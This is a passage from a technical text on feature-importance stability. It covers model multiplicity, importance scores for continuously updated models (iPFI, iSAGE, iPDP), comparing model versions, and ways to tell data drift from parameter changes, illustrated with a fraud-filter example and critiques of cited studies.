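If two features' average importance differs by half a standard deviation, ranking them reliably requires averaging 11 models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues estimate $\Delta/\sigma$ at about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. They also report that reversals for this pair disappeared when they averaged 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare. By their formula, an average over 50 models would still put the pair in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

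Single models can often reverse the order of a pair that passes the test. Caraker and colleagues state that reversals will be rare, at about 2.5% or less, when $Z$ is at least 1.96, but that doesn't follow from their own formula. With 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 means that $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.39, so a single model reverses the order about 35% of the time. The test shows whether the average order is established, and with enough models it will detect a difference too small to matter in any one of them. For single models to reverse the order less than 5% of the time, $Z$ would have to be at least 8.2 with 25 models.

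Whether two features tie can also depend on how many models the analyst trained. Even if the features are interchangeable in the world, they rarely have exactly the same average importance in a finite dataset, so averaging over enough random seeds will rank one above the other. New data could reverse that order. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is better suited to questions about the world because it also resamples the data.

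### What happens at each retraining

A bank that retrains its filter from scratch every month may get a different member of the Rashomon set each time. Suppose a pair of features has just passed the test with 25 models, so each new filter has a 35% chance of reversing their order. If the training runs are independent, two consecutive filters will rank the two features in different orders 45% of the time, even if nothing about fraud or the payments has changed.

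Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent the rankings from changing, because each month brings new data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with the same seed, each on a different 80% of the cases, and found 45 unstable pairs. When they instead trained on the same cases, with random subsampling inside the algorithm, they found 67.

They also simulated 50 rounds of retraining on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise before each round. The rank correlation with the first round's ranking fell to 0.65 by round 10, 0.34 by round 20 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. Caraker and colleagues attribute the rise to the noise levelling off, but levelling off would explain a plateau better than a rise, and a single series may just fluctuate. Because the data got noisier every round, the experiment can't separate the effect of picking another good model from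 the effect of worse data. A second series without added noise would have helped.

If the bank updates its existing filter instead, the filter will probably stay close to the same member of the set, so its ranking may look steadier without being any better supported by the data. Averaging the importances from successive months combines the randomness of training with real changes in the data, so it can't replace DASH. DASH requires several models trained on the same month's payments, so with 25 models a monthly ranking takes 25 times as much training.

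### What the average leaves out about the model in use

One objection is that the bank uses only one filter, so its ranking only has to be right about that filter. Caraker and colleagues partly agree. They write that the theorem is about the Rashomon set and that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Someone who asks only about the snapshot doesn't need a ranking that is stable in their sense, and in that case the theorem doesn't rule out a ranking that is faithful and complete.

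Averaging importances across models can give the wrong answer when the question is about one particular model. The average for filters A and B is 0.572 for each distance, which is a tie. But if the bank uses filter A, a fault in the first distance raises the error by 0.952 and a fault in the second by 0.192. An engineer who relied on the tie would protect both data feeds equally. The average also doesn't describe a filter with averaged weights, for which both importances are 0.500. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people debugging a deployed model use its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

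Their claim about fairness audits is harder to accept. They argue that when a proxy for race is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance, whether an audit finds that a model relies on the proxy depends on chance, because two auditors whose models had different random seeds could reach opposite conclusions. But those auditors would be examining different models, so both could be right. If a lender's deployed model relies on the proxy, the existence of an equally accurate model that doesn't is no defence. It may even strengthen the case against the lender, who could have used the other model without losing accuracy.

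The objection fails when someone uses the ranking to draw conclusions about more than the snapshot. A bank that trained only filter A might tell its investigators that distance from home is the better sign of fraud, even though the two distances are equally informative. It might also expect next month's filter to depend on the same feature.

Explaining decisions to individual customers is the hardest case. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used. DASH gave each applicant one consistent answer, with some kinds of income tied. That answer would stay the same after retraining with another seed, but the reason given could have played little part in the decision of the model that rejected the applicant.

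## How can importance be measured while the model is changing?

A bank that updates its fraud filter after every labelled payment can go through thousands of snapshots in a day, each with its own feature importances. Recomputing the scores at regular intervals would track the changes, but some scores take too long to compute. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) timed SHAP on an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keeps learning as new cases arrive. Its 100 trees used eight features to predict whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall. Explaining 1,000 cases took 2,982 seconds, or nearly 50 minutes. Training on about 36,000 cases took 1,075 seconds, so explaining a case took about 100 times as long as learning from one.

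Permutation importance is faster, but its scores can become outdated between computations. If the bank recomputes it every 10,000 payments and the filter changes right after a computation, the latest scores describe the old filter for almost 10,000 payments. Shorter intervals contain fewer payments, which makes the scores noisier. The bank could add older payments to reduce the noise, but then it would be testing the current filter on fraud that may be out of date.

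### Updating the score with each payment

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, avoid the gaps by keeping a running score for each feature. When a labelled payment arrives, the method goes through these steps for every feature:

1. It draws a value of the feature from an earlier payment.
2. It runs the current filter on the new payment as it is, and again with the drawn value in place of the real one.
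3. It subtracts the first error from the second.
4. It moves the running score a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that difference.

With $f_t$ for the current filter and $\tilde x_t$ for the payment with the drawn value, the calculation is

$$\lambda_t=|f_t(\tilde x_t)-y_t|-|f_t(x_t)-y_t|,\qquad \hat\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\,\lambda_t.$$

Only then does the filter learn from the payment, so the method always tests it on a payment it hasn't seen.

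For the genuine purchase in the first example, with amount 2 and distance 1, the filter's error was 0.802. If the method draws a distance of −1.5 from an earlier payment, the log-odds fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and the error falls to 0.599. The difference, −0.203, is negative because the filter was wrong about this payment and would have done better with the wrong distance. If the running score for distance was 0.100 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the new score is $0.99\times0.100-0.01\times0.203=0.097$. A single comparison can easily have the wrong sign, so the score is useful only as an average over many comparisons.

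For each payment, the filter runs once on the original values and once more for each feature, so 18 features require 19 runs. Fumagalli and colleagues averaged ten draws per feature in their experiments and gave the interval method the same number of model runs. The benefit they report is therefore scores that are always up to date, rather than less total computation. The method also needs labels, so each score is delayed until they arrive.

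### Where the replacement values come from

The simplest choice is uniform sampling, in which every earlier payment is equally likely to supply the value. A computer can do this without storing the whole stream by keeping a fixed number of payments and giving each new one a smaller and smaller chance of being stored.

Geometric sampling favours recent payments. The computer stores $L$ payments, and each new payment replaces a randomly chosen one. The probability that a value drawn at step $s$ comes from payment $r$ is then

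$$\frac1L\Big(1-\frac1L\Big)^{s-r-1},$$

apart from the payments that filled the store at the start. Suppose the data change after 10,000 payments. A hundred payments later, uniform sampling still draws an old value 99% of the time, while geometric sampling with $L=100$ does so 37% of the time. After 1,000 payments, the figures are 91% and nearly zero.

Old values can distort the score even if the model is perfect and never changes. Take a single feature $x$ with variance 1, an outcome equal to $x$, and a model that predicts it exactly. Replacing $x$ with another current value $x'$ raises the squared error by $(x'-x)^2$, which is 2 on average. If the average of $x$ then rises by 3 and the replacements still come from before the rise, the average increase in error is $2+3^2=11$. A thousand payments after the change, uniform sampling would give an importance of about 10.2, and geometric sampling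 would give 2.0, the correct value for the current data.

Fumagalli and colleagues found the same problem in real electricity data. After 20,000 cases, they swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another feature and let the forest adapt. They scaled the importances to between 0 and 1 and added up their differences from the interval computations over all features. Before the swap, the median total was 0.041 for uniform sampling and 0.037 for geometric sampling. Afterwards, it was 0.353 for uniform sampling and still 0.037 for geometric. They recommend geometric sampling when the inputs may drift, and consider uniform sampling suitable when they don't, for example when processing a large fixed dataset piece by piece.

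### Choosing how fast the score forgets

The rate $\alpha$ corresponds roughly to averaging over the last $N$ payments, with

$$\alpha=\frac{2}{N+1}.$$

The formula comes from setting the average age of the payments equal in both methods. That age is $(N-1)/2$ in a window and $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ with smoothing. If the comparisons are independent, both methods also reduce the noise to $1/\sqrt N$ of that in one comparison. But smoothing still gives about 13.5% of the weight to payments from before the last $N$, which a window drops completely.

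Smoothing also delays the score. Suppose there is no noise and a feature's true importance falls at once from 1 to 0. With $\alpha=0.01$, the score after $k$ payments is $0.99^k$, which is about 0.5 after 69 payments, even though no snapshot had an importance of 0.5. If another feature's importance rises from 0 to 1 at the same moment, the two scores are about equal after 69 payments, as though the model relied equally on both features, but every snapshot relied on only one of them.

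| Rate $\alpha$ | Window $N$ | Payments until the score falls to 0.5 | Until it falls to 0.1 | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 7 | 22 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 69 | 229 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 693 | 2,301 | 2% |

A smoothed importance score lags behind the model, which itself takes time to learn a change. Suppose a learner has a step size of 0.01 and one feature, which is either 1 or −1, and the best weight jumps from 0 to 1. With squared error, the feature's permutation importance is twice the product of the learned weight and the best weight, so it rises from 0 to 2 as the learner catches up. On average, the feature's importance in the current model reaches 1 after 69 observations, while the smoothed score with $\alpha=0.01$ takes about 167.

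Fumagalli and colleagues found values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. A fraud filter probably needs a much smaller one. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to averaging over 199 payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, those contain 0.2 frauds on average, so most of the time the score would describe how the filter handles genuine payments. Averaging over about 100 frauds takes 100,000 payments, or an $\alpha$ of 0.00002. After a sudden change, the score would then take about 35,000 payments to move halfway to its new value.

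### What the theorems guarantee

For a model that doesn't change, with importance $\phi$, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the bias disappears exponentially:

$$\phi-\mathbb E[\hat\phi_t]=(1-\alpha)^{t-t_0+1}\,\phi,$$

where $t_0$ is the step at which the scoring begins. With $\alpha=0.001$, the average score after 1,000 payments would be only 63% of the true importance. This formula is correct for a running score that starts at zero. In their definition of the method, however, the score starts at the value of the first comparison, which has the right average already, so there should be no bias at all.

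With uniform sampling, the variance is at most of the order of $-\alpha\log\alpha$, which shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ does. With geometric sampling, the bound is of the order of $\alpha+1/L$. A smaller $\alpha$ can't make this bound arbitrarily small unless the store's size $L$ also grows, because comparisons close together in time keep reusing the same stored values. Both bounds apply to the average over all possible draws, and a single run has additional noise from its own draws.

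When the model changes, the score averages the importances of many snapshots, so it can be biased for the current one:

$$\big|\mathbb E[\hat\phi_t]-\phi(f_t)\big|\;\le\;\delta+\delta_S+O\big((1-\alpha)^t\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is an upper limit on the average difference between the current model's outputs and those of any earlier model since scoring began. The term $\delta_S$ is the same limit for inputs with the feature replaced. The variance bounds keep the same form if the covariances between comparisons stay below a fixed limit.

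The bound is useful for a model that is stabilizing. After a large change it gives very little information, because $\delta$ covers every earlier model, including those that hardly affect the score any more. The theorems also assume independent data from one unchanging distribution, so they do not cover concept drift. The evidence that the method works under drift comes from experiments.

### How iPFI performed under drift

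Fumagalli and colleagues first checked the method on five datasets with models that had finished training. The median total error, measured against ordinary permutation importance on the whole dataset, ranged from 0.010 for simulated loan applications to 0.132 for a bank's marketing calls. The marketing data have 17 features, so even the largest median error averages less than 0.01 per feature.

They then trained adaptive random forests on streams of simulated loan applications and changed the data after 10,000 cases. In one stream, they changed the approval rule from using salary and age to using education and age. In another, they kept the rule but swapped the values of education and age with those of two unimportant features, car and salary. In both streams, the scores moved to the newly important features. The median error against interval computations fell from 0.071 to 0.022 after the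 rule change and rose from 0.023 to 0.047 after the swap.

The paper describes the detection as instant, but these figures are for $\alpha=0.001$, at which the score needs 693 cases to cover half of a sudden change. That delay looks immediate on a plot of 20,000 cases. The interval computations also average over many snapshots, so a small error shows that the two methods agree, not that either matches the forest at a given moment.

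The drawback of a small $\alpha$ is clearer in another stream, where the rule changed only after 15,000 cases and the scores had less time to recover. With geometric sampling and $\alpha=0.001$, the median error was 0.061 before the change and 0.246 after it. With $\alpha=0.01$, it was 0.128 before and 0.077 after. The larger $\alpha$ made the scores noisier before the change but much more accurate after it.

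In the stream where the rule first used salary and age, the forest also gave importance to commission, which the rule ignored. In these simulated data, applicants with a salary above 75,000 get no commission, and the others get a random amount between 10,000 and 75,000. A forest can therefore learn from the commission whether the salary is above 75,000. The forest probably did use commission, as the score indicated, but it would be wrong to conclude that commission affected who got a loan.

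### iSAGE and two ways of removing a feature

Permutation importances don't add up to a meaningful total, so it is hard to say how much of a model's accuracy a feature accounts for. SAGE values avoid this problem because they add up to the model's total reduction in loss. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) adapts SAGE to changing models by replacing its average over a dataset with a running score.

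For each new case, the method puts the features in a random order. It starts with the loss of a running average of the model's predictions. Then it reveals the features one by one, fills in those still hidden with sampled values, and credits each feature with the resulting fall in loss. The running score for each feature moves towards this credit at the rate $\alpha$.

Payment B from the earlier table had amount 1 and distance 1 and was fraudulent. With weights $(0.5,0.4)$ and an average prediction of 0.5, the loss starts at 0.693. If the method reveals distance first and draws −1 as a stand-in for the amount, the log-odds are −0.1 and the loss rises to 0.744, so distance gets a credit of −0.051. Revealing the real amount lowers the loss to 0.341, so amount gets 0.403. The two credits add up to 0.352, the total reduction in loss for this payment. With $d$ features and $m$ draws per feature,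 each case takes about $dm$ model runs, or about 90 for 18 features and five draws.

Like SHAP, iSAGE has an interventional version, which breaks the correlations between features, and an observational version, which is meant to keep them. The interventional version draws from a geometric store of recent cases. The observational version trains a decision tree for each feature to predict it from the others, and updates the tree as cases arrive. Each leaf of the tree has its own store of recent cases. To fill in a missing distance, the method follows the payment down the distance tree and draws from the store at the leaf it reaches. If a split along the way uses another missing feature, the method picks a branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of past cases that took it.

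Preserving the correlations takes much more memory. If each store holds 100 cases, the interventional version keeps 100 cases in total. The observational version has a store in every leaf, so 18 trees with 32 leaves each would keep up to 57,600. The observational version also fills in each missing feature separately, so it doesn't necessarily preserve the correlations between two features that are both missing.

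Muschalik and colleagues compared the versions on the loan simulation in which commission depends on salary. The interventional version gave commission clear importance, while the observational version gave it almost none and assigned the importance to salary and age instead. They explain that salary already contains the useful information in commission, which is true once salary is known, but SAGE also averages over orders in which commission comes before salary. The rule in this simulation approves applicants aged 60 or over only if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000, so for them a commission of zero rules out a loan. An exact observational calculation should therefore give commission some importance, and the near-zero score may partly reflect errors in the trees' approximation. The interventional version is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what happens if the commission data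 fail.

### How iSAGE compares with a sliding window

Calculating the true importances of a constantly changing model takes too much computation, so Muschalik and colleagues built streams for which they already knew them. They trained six forests, each on a different loan rule, and calculated each forest's SAGE values in advance. The stream then switched at random between the rules, and the model switched to the matching forest each time. They compared iSAGE, using the equivalent $\alpha$, with ordinary SAGE recomputed from scratch on a sliding window of the last 1,000 cases. One version of the sliding-window method used the same number of model runs as iSAGE, and another used 20 times as many. The table gives the mean squared errors.

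| Average cases between switches | iSAGE | Sliding window, same cost | Sliding window, 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The sliding window does badly because it applies the current forest to old cases. After a switch, the window still contains cases that follow the previous rule, and the new forest gets many of them wrong. iSAGE tests each case when it arrives, using the forest in use at the time, so its score after a switch is a mixture of two correct values, while the window gives values that were not correct for either forest. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a real model adapts gradually instead of switching when the data does. In some of the streams, the sliding window reached the new values sooner, since it eventually drops the old cases altogether.

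The theoretical guarantees for iSAGE cover only a fixed model and unchanging data. In that case, with enough draws to fill in the missing features, the expected value of its estimates approaches the true SAGE values, with a variance proportional to $\alpha$.

Scores based on the loss can also help find faults in the data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrated this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms. A plot of one room's effect on the loss showed that the feature went from helping the predictions to harming them. Muschalik and colleagues simulated a water network with 29 pressure sensors and continuously trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the readings. When a sensor failed, its iSAGE value made it easy to identify.

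Accuracy alone can miss changes like these. In the electricity data, the feature *vicprice* is always zero for about the first 20,000 cases and then begins to vary. Both iPFI and iSAGE showed that the forest's reliance on the features changed at that point, but a plot of its accuracy would not have shown this.

### Changes that an importance score hides

An importance score doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so it can be the same before and after that effect completely reverses. Suppose the outcome equals a feature with variance 1, and later equals minus that feature. Once the model has adapted, its weight on the feature has changed from 1 to −1, but the permutation importance under squared error is 2 in both cases.

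A partial dependence plot would show the reversal. It gives the model's average output at each value of a feature, with the other features as they occur in the data. Recomputing it after every update would mean running the model on all stored cases for each point on the curve. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the model only on the newest case, once for each point, and smooths the curve over time. The points also move as the feature's range changes. The smoothed averages start at zero, so the method divides them by $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ to remove the initial bias. In the example, the line would gradually tilt from rising to falling and would be nearly flat for a period in between. That flatness would again be partly due to smoothing.

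### Comparing two versions of a model

A bank that retrains its filter once a month will probably want to know how the new version differs from the old one. The simplest method is to compute importance for both and compare the rankings. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) did this with SHAP for an industrial model that predicted a property of flue gas. The order of the features stayed nearly the same under three ways of updating the model, although the data had drifted and the sizes of the scores varied.

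Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, compare the versions case by case. For the old model A and the new model B, they subtract one attribution from the other for the same input:

$$\Delta\phi_j(x)=\phi_{B,j}(x)-\phi_{A,j}(x).$$

Their attribution is the change in a model's score when a feature goes from its actual value to its average in the training data. The score is for the class that model B predicts. When the genuine purchase moved the fraud filter's weights from $(0.5,0.4)$ to $(0.179,0.240)$, the attribution of amount for that payment fell from 1.0 to 0.358 and that of distance from 0.4 to 0.240. These changes of −0.642 and −0.160 add up to −0.802, which is the full change in the log-odds, from 1.4 to 0.598.

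This doesn't work when features interact. If model A always returns 0 and model B returns $x_1x_2$, switching from A to B raises the output for the input $(2,1)$ by 2. Setting either feature to its average of zero removes the whole product, so each attribution rises by 2, for a total of 4. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore measure the average gap between the summed attribution changes and the change in the output. They also calculate how strongly the sizes of the attribution and output changes correlate across cases, and how much the two models' top ten features overlap.

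The experiments covered five kinds of model on three small datasets, with three pairs of versions for each combination, making 45 comparisons. In five comparisons, the attributions accounted exactly for the change in output and the top ten features were identical. All five involved a change of setting that made little or no difference to the model, such as a different search method for finding the same nearest neighbours, so they mainly confirm that the software doesn't report changes where there are none.

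The results for random forests are less convincing than the paper suggests by emphasising the high average correlation of 0.81 between attribution changes and output changes. The attribution changes had an average total size of 36.2, and their sum missed the change in output by 29.6 on average. The correlation shows that cases with large changes in attribution also had large changes in output, but it doesn't show that the method credited the right features. The attribution changes are probably so large partly because of the use of log-odds, which become extreme when all the trees in a forest agree. The wine dataset also has only 13 features, so it isn't very informative that the top ten contained nearly all of the change there.

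Delta-Audit needs little computation because it uses at most 256 test cases. With 30 features, that takes about 16,000 model runs for the two versions together, and the attributions don't require labels. However, nearly all the updates in the tests were changes to a model's settings, so the tests provide little evidence about models that change by learning from new data.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, applied the same subtraction to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, and it then recommended urgent care less often when given 93 descriptions of emergencies. In one example, attributions for the new model alone ranked "headache" as the most important word. Subtracting the old model's attributions showed that "mild" had gained the most importance, and this result held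 in three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

They also fine-tuned a copy of the original model in the same way on correct medical advice. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations didn't change significantly, so fine-tuning on medical text alone probably didn't cause the drop. A bank could run a similar control by retraining its filter on another sample from the old period and checking how far the attributions move. Ciaperoni and colleagues still describe differences in attribution as "primarily correlational", because these differences don't establish how the model's behaviour changed. A related method, DeltaSHAP, divides the change in a prediction over time among the features, for example as a patient's condition develops (*Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates*, 2026).

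### Recomputing only after a drift alarm

Another way to save computation is to measure importance only when something seems to have changed. Fumagalli and colleagues describe an earlier method from their group that combines permutation importance with a drift detector. The detector raises an alarm when the model's recent accuracy differs significantly from its earlier accuracy. The method then collects a fixed number of new labelled cases and measures how often the current model disagrees with a stored copy of the old one. If the two models disagree often enough, the method reports how much each feature's permutation importance has risen or fallen since the last report.

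This takes little computation between alarms, but the bank has to wait for the detector to react and then for the new labels before it gets a report. The method can't detect another change while it is collecting those labels. It can also miss a change in reliance that leaves accuracy about the same, such as the one in the electricity data. And because it measures the old importances on old cases and the new ones on new cases, a difference between them may come from the data as well as from the model.

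DAFI, a method by Belkhiter and colleagues, uses drift to choose between two importance scores. It compares each feature's distribution in the last two batches of training data and computes SHAP if the total difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it uses a much faster score for decision trees, which measures how well the splits on a feature separate the outcomes. Compared with computing SHAP every time, DAFI cut running time by 55% on mobile-network data, 35% on electricity data and 34% on weather data.

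They measured how often each method put the top features in exactly the same order as SHAP:

| Data | Fast score alone | DAFI | Rough estimate for random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| Electricity | 39% | 76% | 79% |
| Weather | 20% | 66% | 73% |

DAFI automatically agrees with SHAP whenever it uses SHAP, so some improvement was inevitable. The last column estimates the agreement from using SHAP equally often but at random times. The estimate uses DAFI's running time, as a fraction of SHAP's, for the share of cases in which DAFI used SHAP. This is only approximate, because SHAP got slower as the researchers added features during the experiment. Still, the results provide no evidence that the drift test picks better times to use SHAP than chance would.

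The test also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift that leaves their distribution unchanged. The fast score and SHAP often rank the same forest's features differently, so anyone following the ranking over time can see it change when DAFI switches scores, even if the forest has stayed the same.

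## When a ranking changes, what has changed?

If amount ranks above distance in March and below it in April, the fraud filter may have started to treat distant payments differently. But the order could also have changed because cardholders travelled more, because thieves changed their habits, or because the analyst drew a different sample of payments. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two rankings alone, and testing each one requires its own comparison.

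### Four causes and how to isolate them

| Cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| New inputs | The same filter on payments from both months |
| New parameters | The old and the new filter on the same payments |
| Changed relation to fraud | Labelled payments with the same features from both months |
| Estimation noise | Repeated calculations within one month, with new samples and new training runs |

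If the relation between the features and fraud changes, an adaptive filter's parameters change once the labels arrive. Permutation importance and SAGE are also affected directly, because they use the outcomes. To test for such a change, an analyst can pool labelled payments from both months and train two models, one with the date as an extra input and one without. If the date improves predictions for new payments with the same features, the relation has probably changed. Every other comparison is subject to estimation noise, so a difference between months means little unless it exceeds the differences between repeated calculations. If the bank retrains from scratch, those repeats should include new random seeds, because changing the seed alone can reorder the features.

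The causes can also combine. Suppose the March filter has weights of 0.5 on amount and 0.4 on distance, and the April filter has 0.5 and 0.45. Meanwhile, the standard deviation of distance rises from 1 to 1.2. With independent, normally distributed features, the average SHAP sizes are:

| Filter and payments | Amount | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| March filter, March payments | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| March filter, April payments | 0.40 | 0.38 |
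| April filter, March payments | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| April filter, April payments | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The ranking reverses only when both the payments and the parameters change. How much of the increase in the importance of distance is due to each depends on which the analyst changes first. The new payments add 0.064 under the old filter and 0.072 under the new one. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value does, attributes 0.068 of the increase to the payments and 0.044 to the parameters.

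### A card-fraud audit with and without retraining

Chenyu Wu separated some of these causes in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, using synthetic card payments from 2019 and 2020 and a model of 500 boosted decision trees. In one version of the audit, Wu trained the model on the first three months and used it unchanged to explain the payments in each of the next 21. In the other, Wu retrained it every month on all the data so far before explaining that month's payments.

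For each month, Wu averaged the SHAP sizes over up to 2,000 payments and scaled them to add up to 1. The audit compared consecutive months by their Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of importances $p$ and $q$ with average $m=(p+q)/2$, this is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}}.$$

The distance is zero if every feature keeps its share of importance. If two features start out equal, a distance of 0.012 means about 1.7 percentage points of importance have moved from one to the other, and 0.037 means about 5.2 points.

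Wu also compared each month's ranking with the first month's, using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.97 means that 1.5% of pairs have swapped order, and 0.71 means that 14.5% have.

| Model | Payments explained | Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | Lowest Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
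| Fixed | All | 0.012 | 0.97 |
| Fixed | Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.89 |
| Retrained monthly | All | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| Retrained monthly | Fraudulent | 0.074 | 0.68 |
| Retrained monthly | Highest-scoring 1% | 0.061 | 0.72 |

For the fixed model, only the payments and the sampling noise changed. Retraining roughly tripled the distance for all traffic and made the ranking much less stable. But the retrained models also received new payments each month, so 0.037 doesn't measure the effect of new parameters alone. Subtracting the fixed model's 0.012 wouldn't isolate that effect, because the distances aren't additive. To measure it, Wu would have had to run each month's model on one fixed set of payments. Retraining on the same data with different seeds would then have shown how much of the change was training noise.

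Wu checked the sampling noise by repeating the all-traffic calculation for the fixed model with other sample sizes. The distance was 0.017 with 1,000 payments, 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. Sampling noise alone would have shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, from 0.017 to 0.012 and 0.008. Most of the fixed model's apparent movement on ordinary traffic is therefore probably noise. A rough fit to the three distances puts the real monthly change at only about 0.005.

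The explanations of fraud cases moved more than the aggregate in both versions, and Wu points out that a single plot for all payments would have hidden this. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because there were only 258 to 592 frauds a month. By the same rough fit, a sample of 400 ordinary payments would give a distance of about 0.026. The fixed model's distance for frauds was 0.057, which is nearly five times the aggregate distance but only about twice the distance for a sample of that size. Even that ratio may be too high if SHAP values vary more among frauds than among ordinary payments. The audit has no confidence intervals that would settle this.

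The highest-scoring 1% are the payments that fraud analysts would review, and a bank can explain their scores without waiting for labels. But a retrained model selects a different 1%, so the feature importances can change just because the payments are different. The data came from a simulator, so the sizes of all these effects may be quite different at a real bank.

*Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (Khazane, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports how feature importances changed in three of Meta's recommendation models, which use between 423 and 1,012 categorical features. After one month, the rank correlation of the top 100 features' importances was 0.85 to 0.92, and 9% to 12% of the top 100 had changed. After two months, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.81, and 20% to 34% had changed. These figures combine the effects of all four causes. Noise may account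 for a substantial part, because Khazane and colleagues estimated the importances by sampling Shapley values, which they had found harder to tune than shuffling.

At the other extreme, *CredWise* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.996 between a credit-risk model's SHAP rankings in 2017 and 2018. The inputs had shifted since the training period, most of all the share of available credit that borrowers were using. So a ranking can stay nearly the same when the inputs change considerably, although *CredWise* warns that this doesn't establish future stability.

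### Weights that move for an uninformative feature

Even when new parameters clearly caused the change, the feature that moved up need not have become more informative. An extension of the earlier suppressor example shows this. Let the outcome again be the excess $s$ of a payment over the cardholder's usual spending, and suppose that the bank's record of the usual level is now imperfect:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d+e.$$

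Here $d$ is the usual level and $e$ is the error in the record. The quantities $s$, $d$ and $e$ are independent and have mean zero. Both $s$ and $e$ have variance 1, and $d$ has variance $v$. The record $x_2$ contains no information about $s$, whatever the value of $v$.

The best weights solve $\Sigma w=c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $c=(1,0)$ contains their covariances with the outcome:

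$$\begin{pmatrix}1+v&v\\v&1+v\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
w_1=\frac{1+v}{1+2v},\qquad w_2=-\frac{v}{1+2v}.$$

Suppose the bank takes over a competitor with both much richer and much poorer customers, and $v$ rises from 0.25 to 4.

| | $v=0.25$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on $x_1$ | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Best weight on $x_2$ | −0.17 | −0.44 |
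| Permutation importance of $x_1$ | 1.74 | 3.09 |
| Permutation importance of $x_2$ | 0.07 | 1.98 |
| Covariance of $x_2$ with the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The weight on $x_2$ grows because there is more variation in usual spending to cancel, and because the record tracks that variation better when its error stays the same size. This can easily change a ranking. Suppose the outcome also includes 0.3 times a third, independent feature with variance 1. That feature keeps a weight of 0.3 and a permutation importance of 0.18, so it ranks above $x_2$ before the takeover and below it afterwards, even though $x_2$, unlike the third feature, is not informative on its own.

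The model should adapt, because with the old weights its mean squared error after the takeover would be 1.83, worse than the 1 from always predicting the average. For a payment with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the best prediction falls from 1.5 to 0.67. The relation of the outcome to the two features together has therefore changed, which is concept drift as defined here. But it would be wrong to tell investigators that usual spending has become a sign of excessive payments. Checking the covariance of $x_2$ with the outcome, which is zero in both periods, would prevent that mistake.

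### Does a stable ranking rule out concept drift?

People also infer from an unchanged ranking that the world has not changed. In *Predicting Market Troughs*, Rao and Rojas (2025) trained a linear classifier to recognise the days just before a low point in the S&P 500 stock index, using data from April 2013 to June 2023, and tested it on the following two years. To check for concept drift, they split the test period in half and compared the average size of each feature's SHAP values in the two halves. The rankings were very similar, and they concluded that the relationships the model had learned "remained valid throughout the hold out period".

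The SHAP values can't support that conclusion. For a linear model, the average size for feature $j$ is

$$|w_j|\;\mathbb E\,\big|x_j-\mathbb E[x_j]\big|.$$

The weights were fixed, so only the spread of the inputs could change the ranking. Rao and Rojas converted every feature to its percentile rank over the previous 252 trading days, which limits how much the spread can vary. They also found that the main inputs had similar distributions in the training and test periods, so the ranking was almost certain to remain stable. Randomly relabelling the test days would not have changed either plot.

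A score that uses labels can change with concept drift even if the model is fixed. If a model returns $x$, which has variance 1, and the outcome is $\beta x$ plus noise, the permutation importance of $x$ under squared error is $2\beta$. If $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the importance falls from 2 to 1, while the average absolute SHAP value stays the same.

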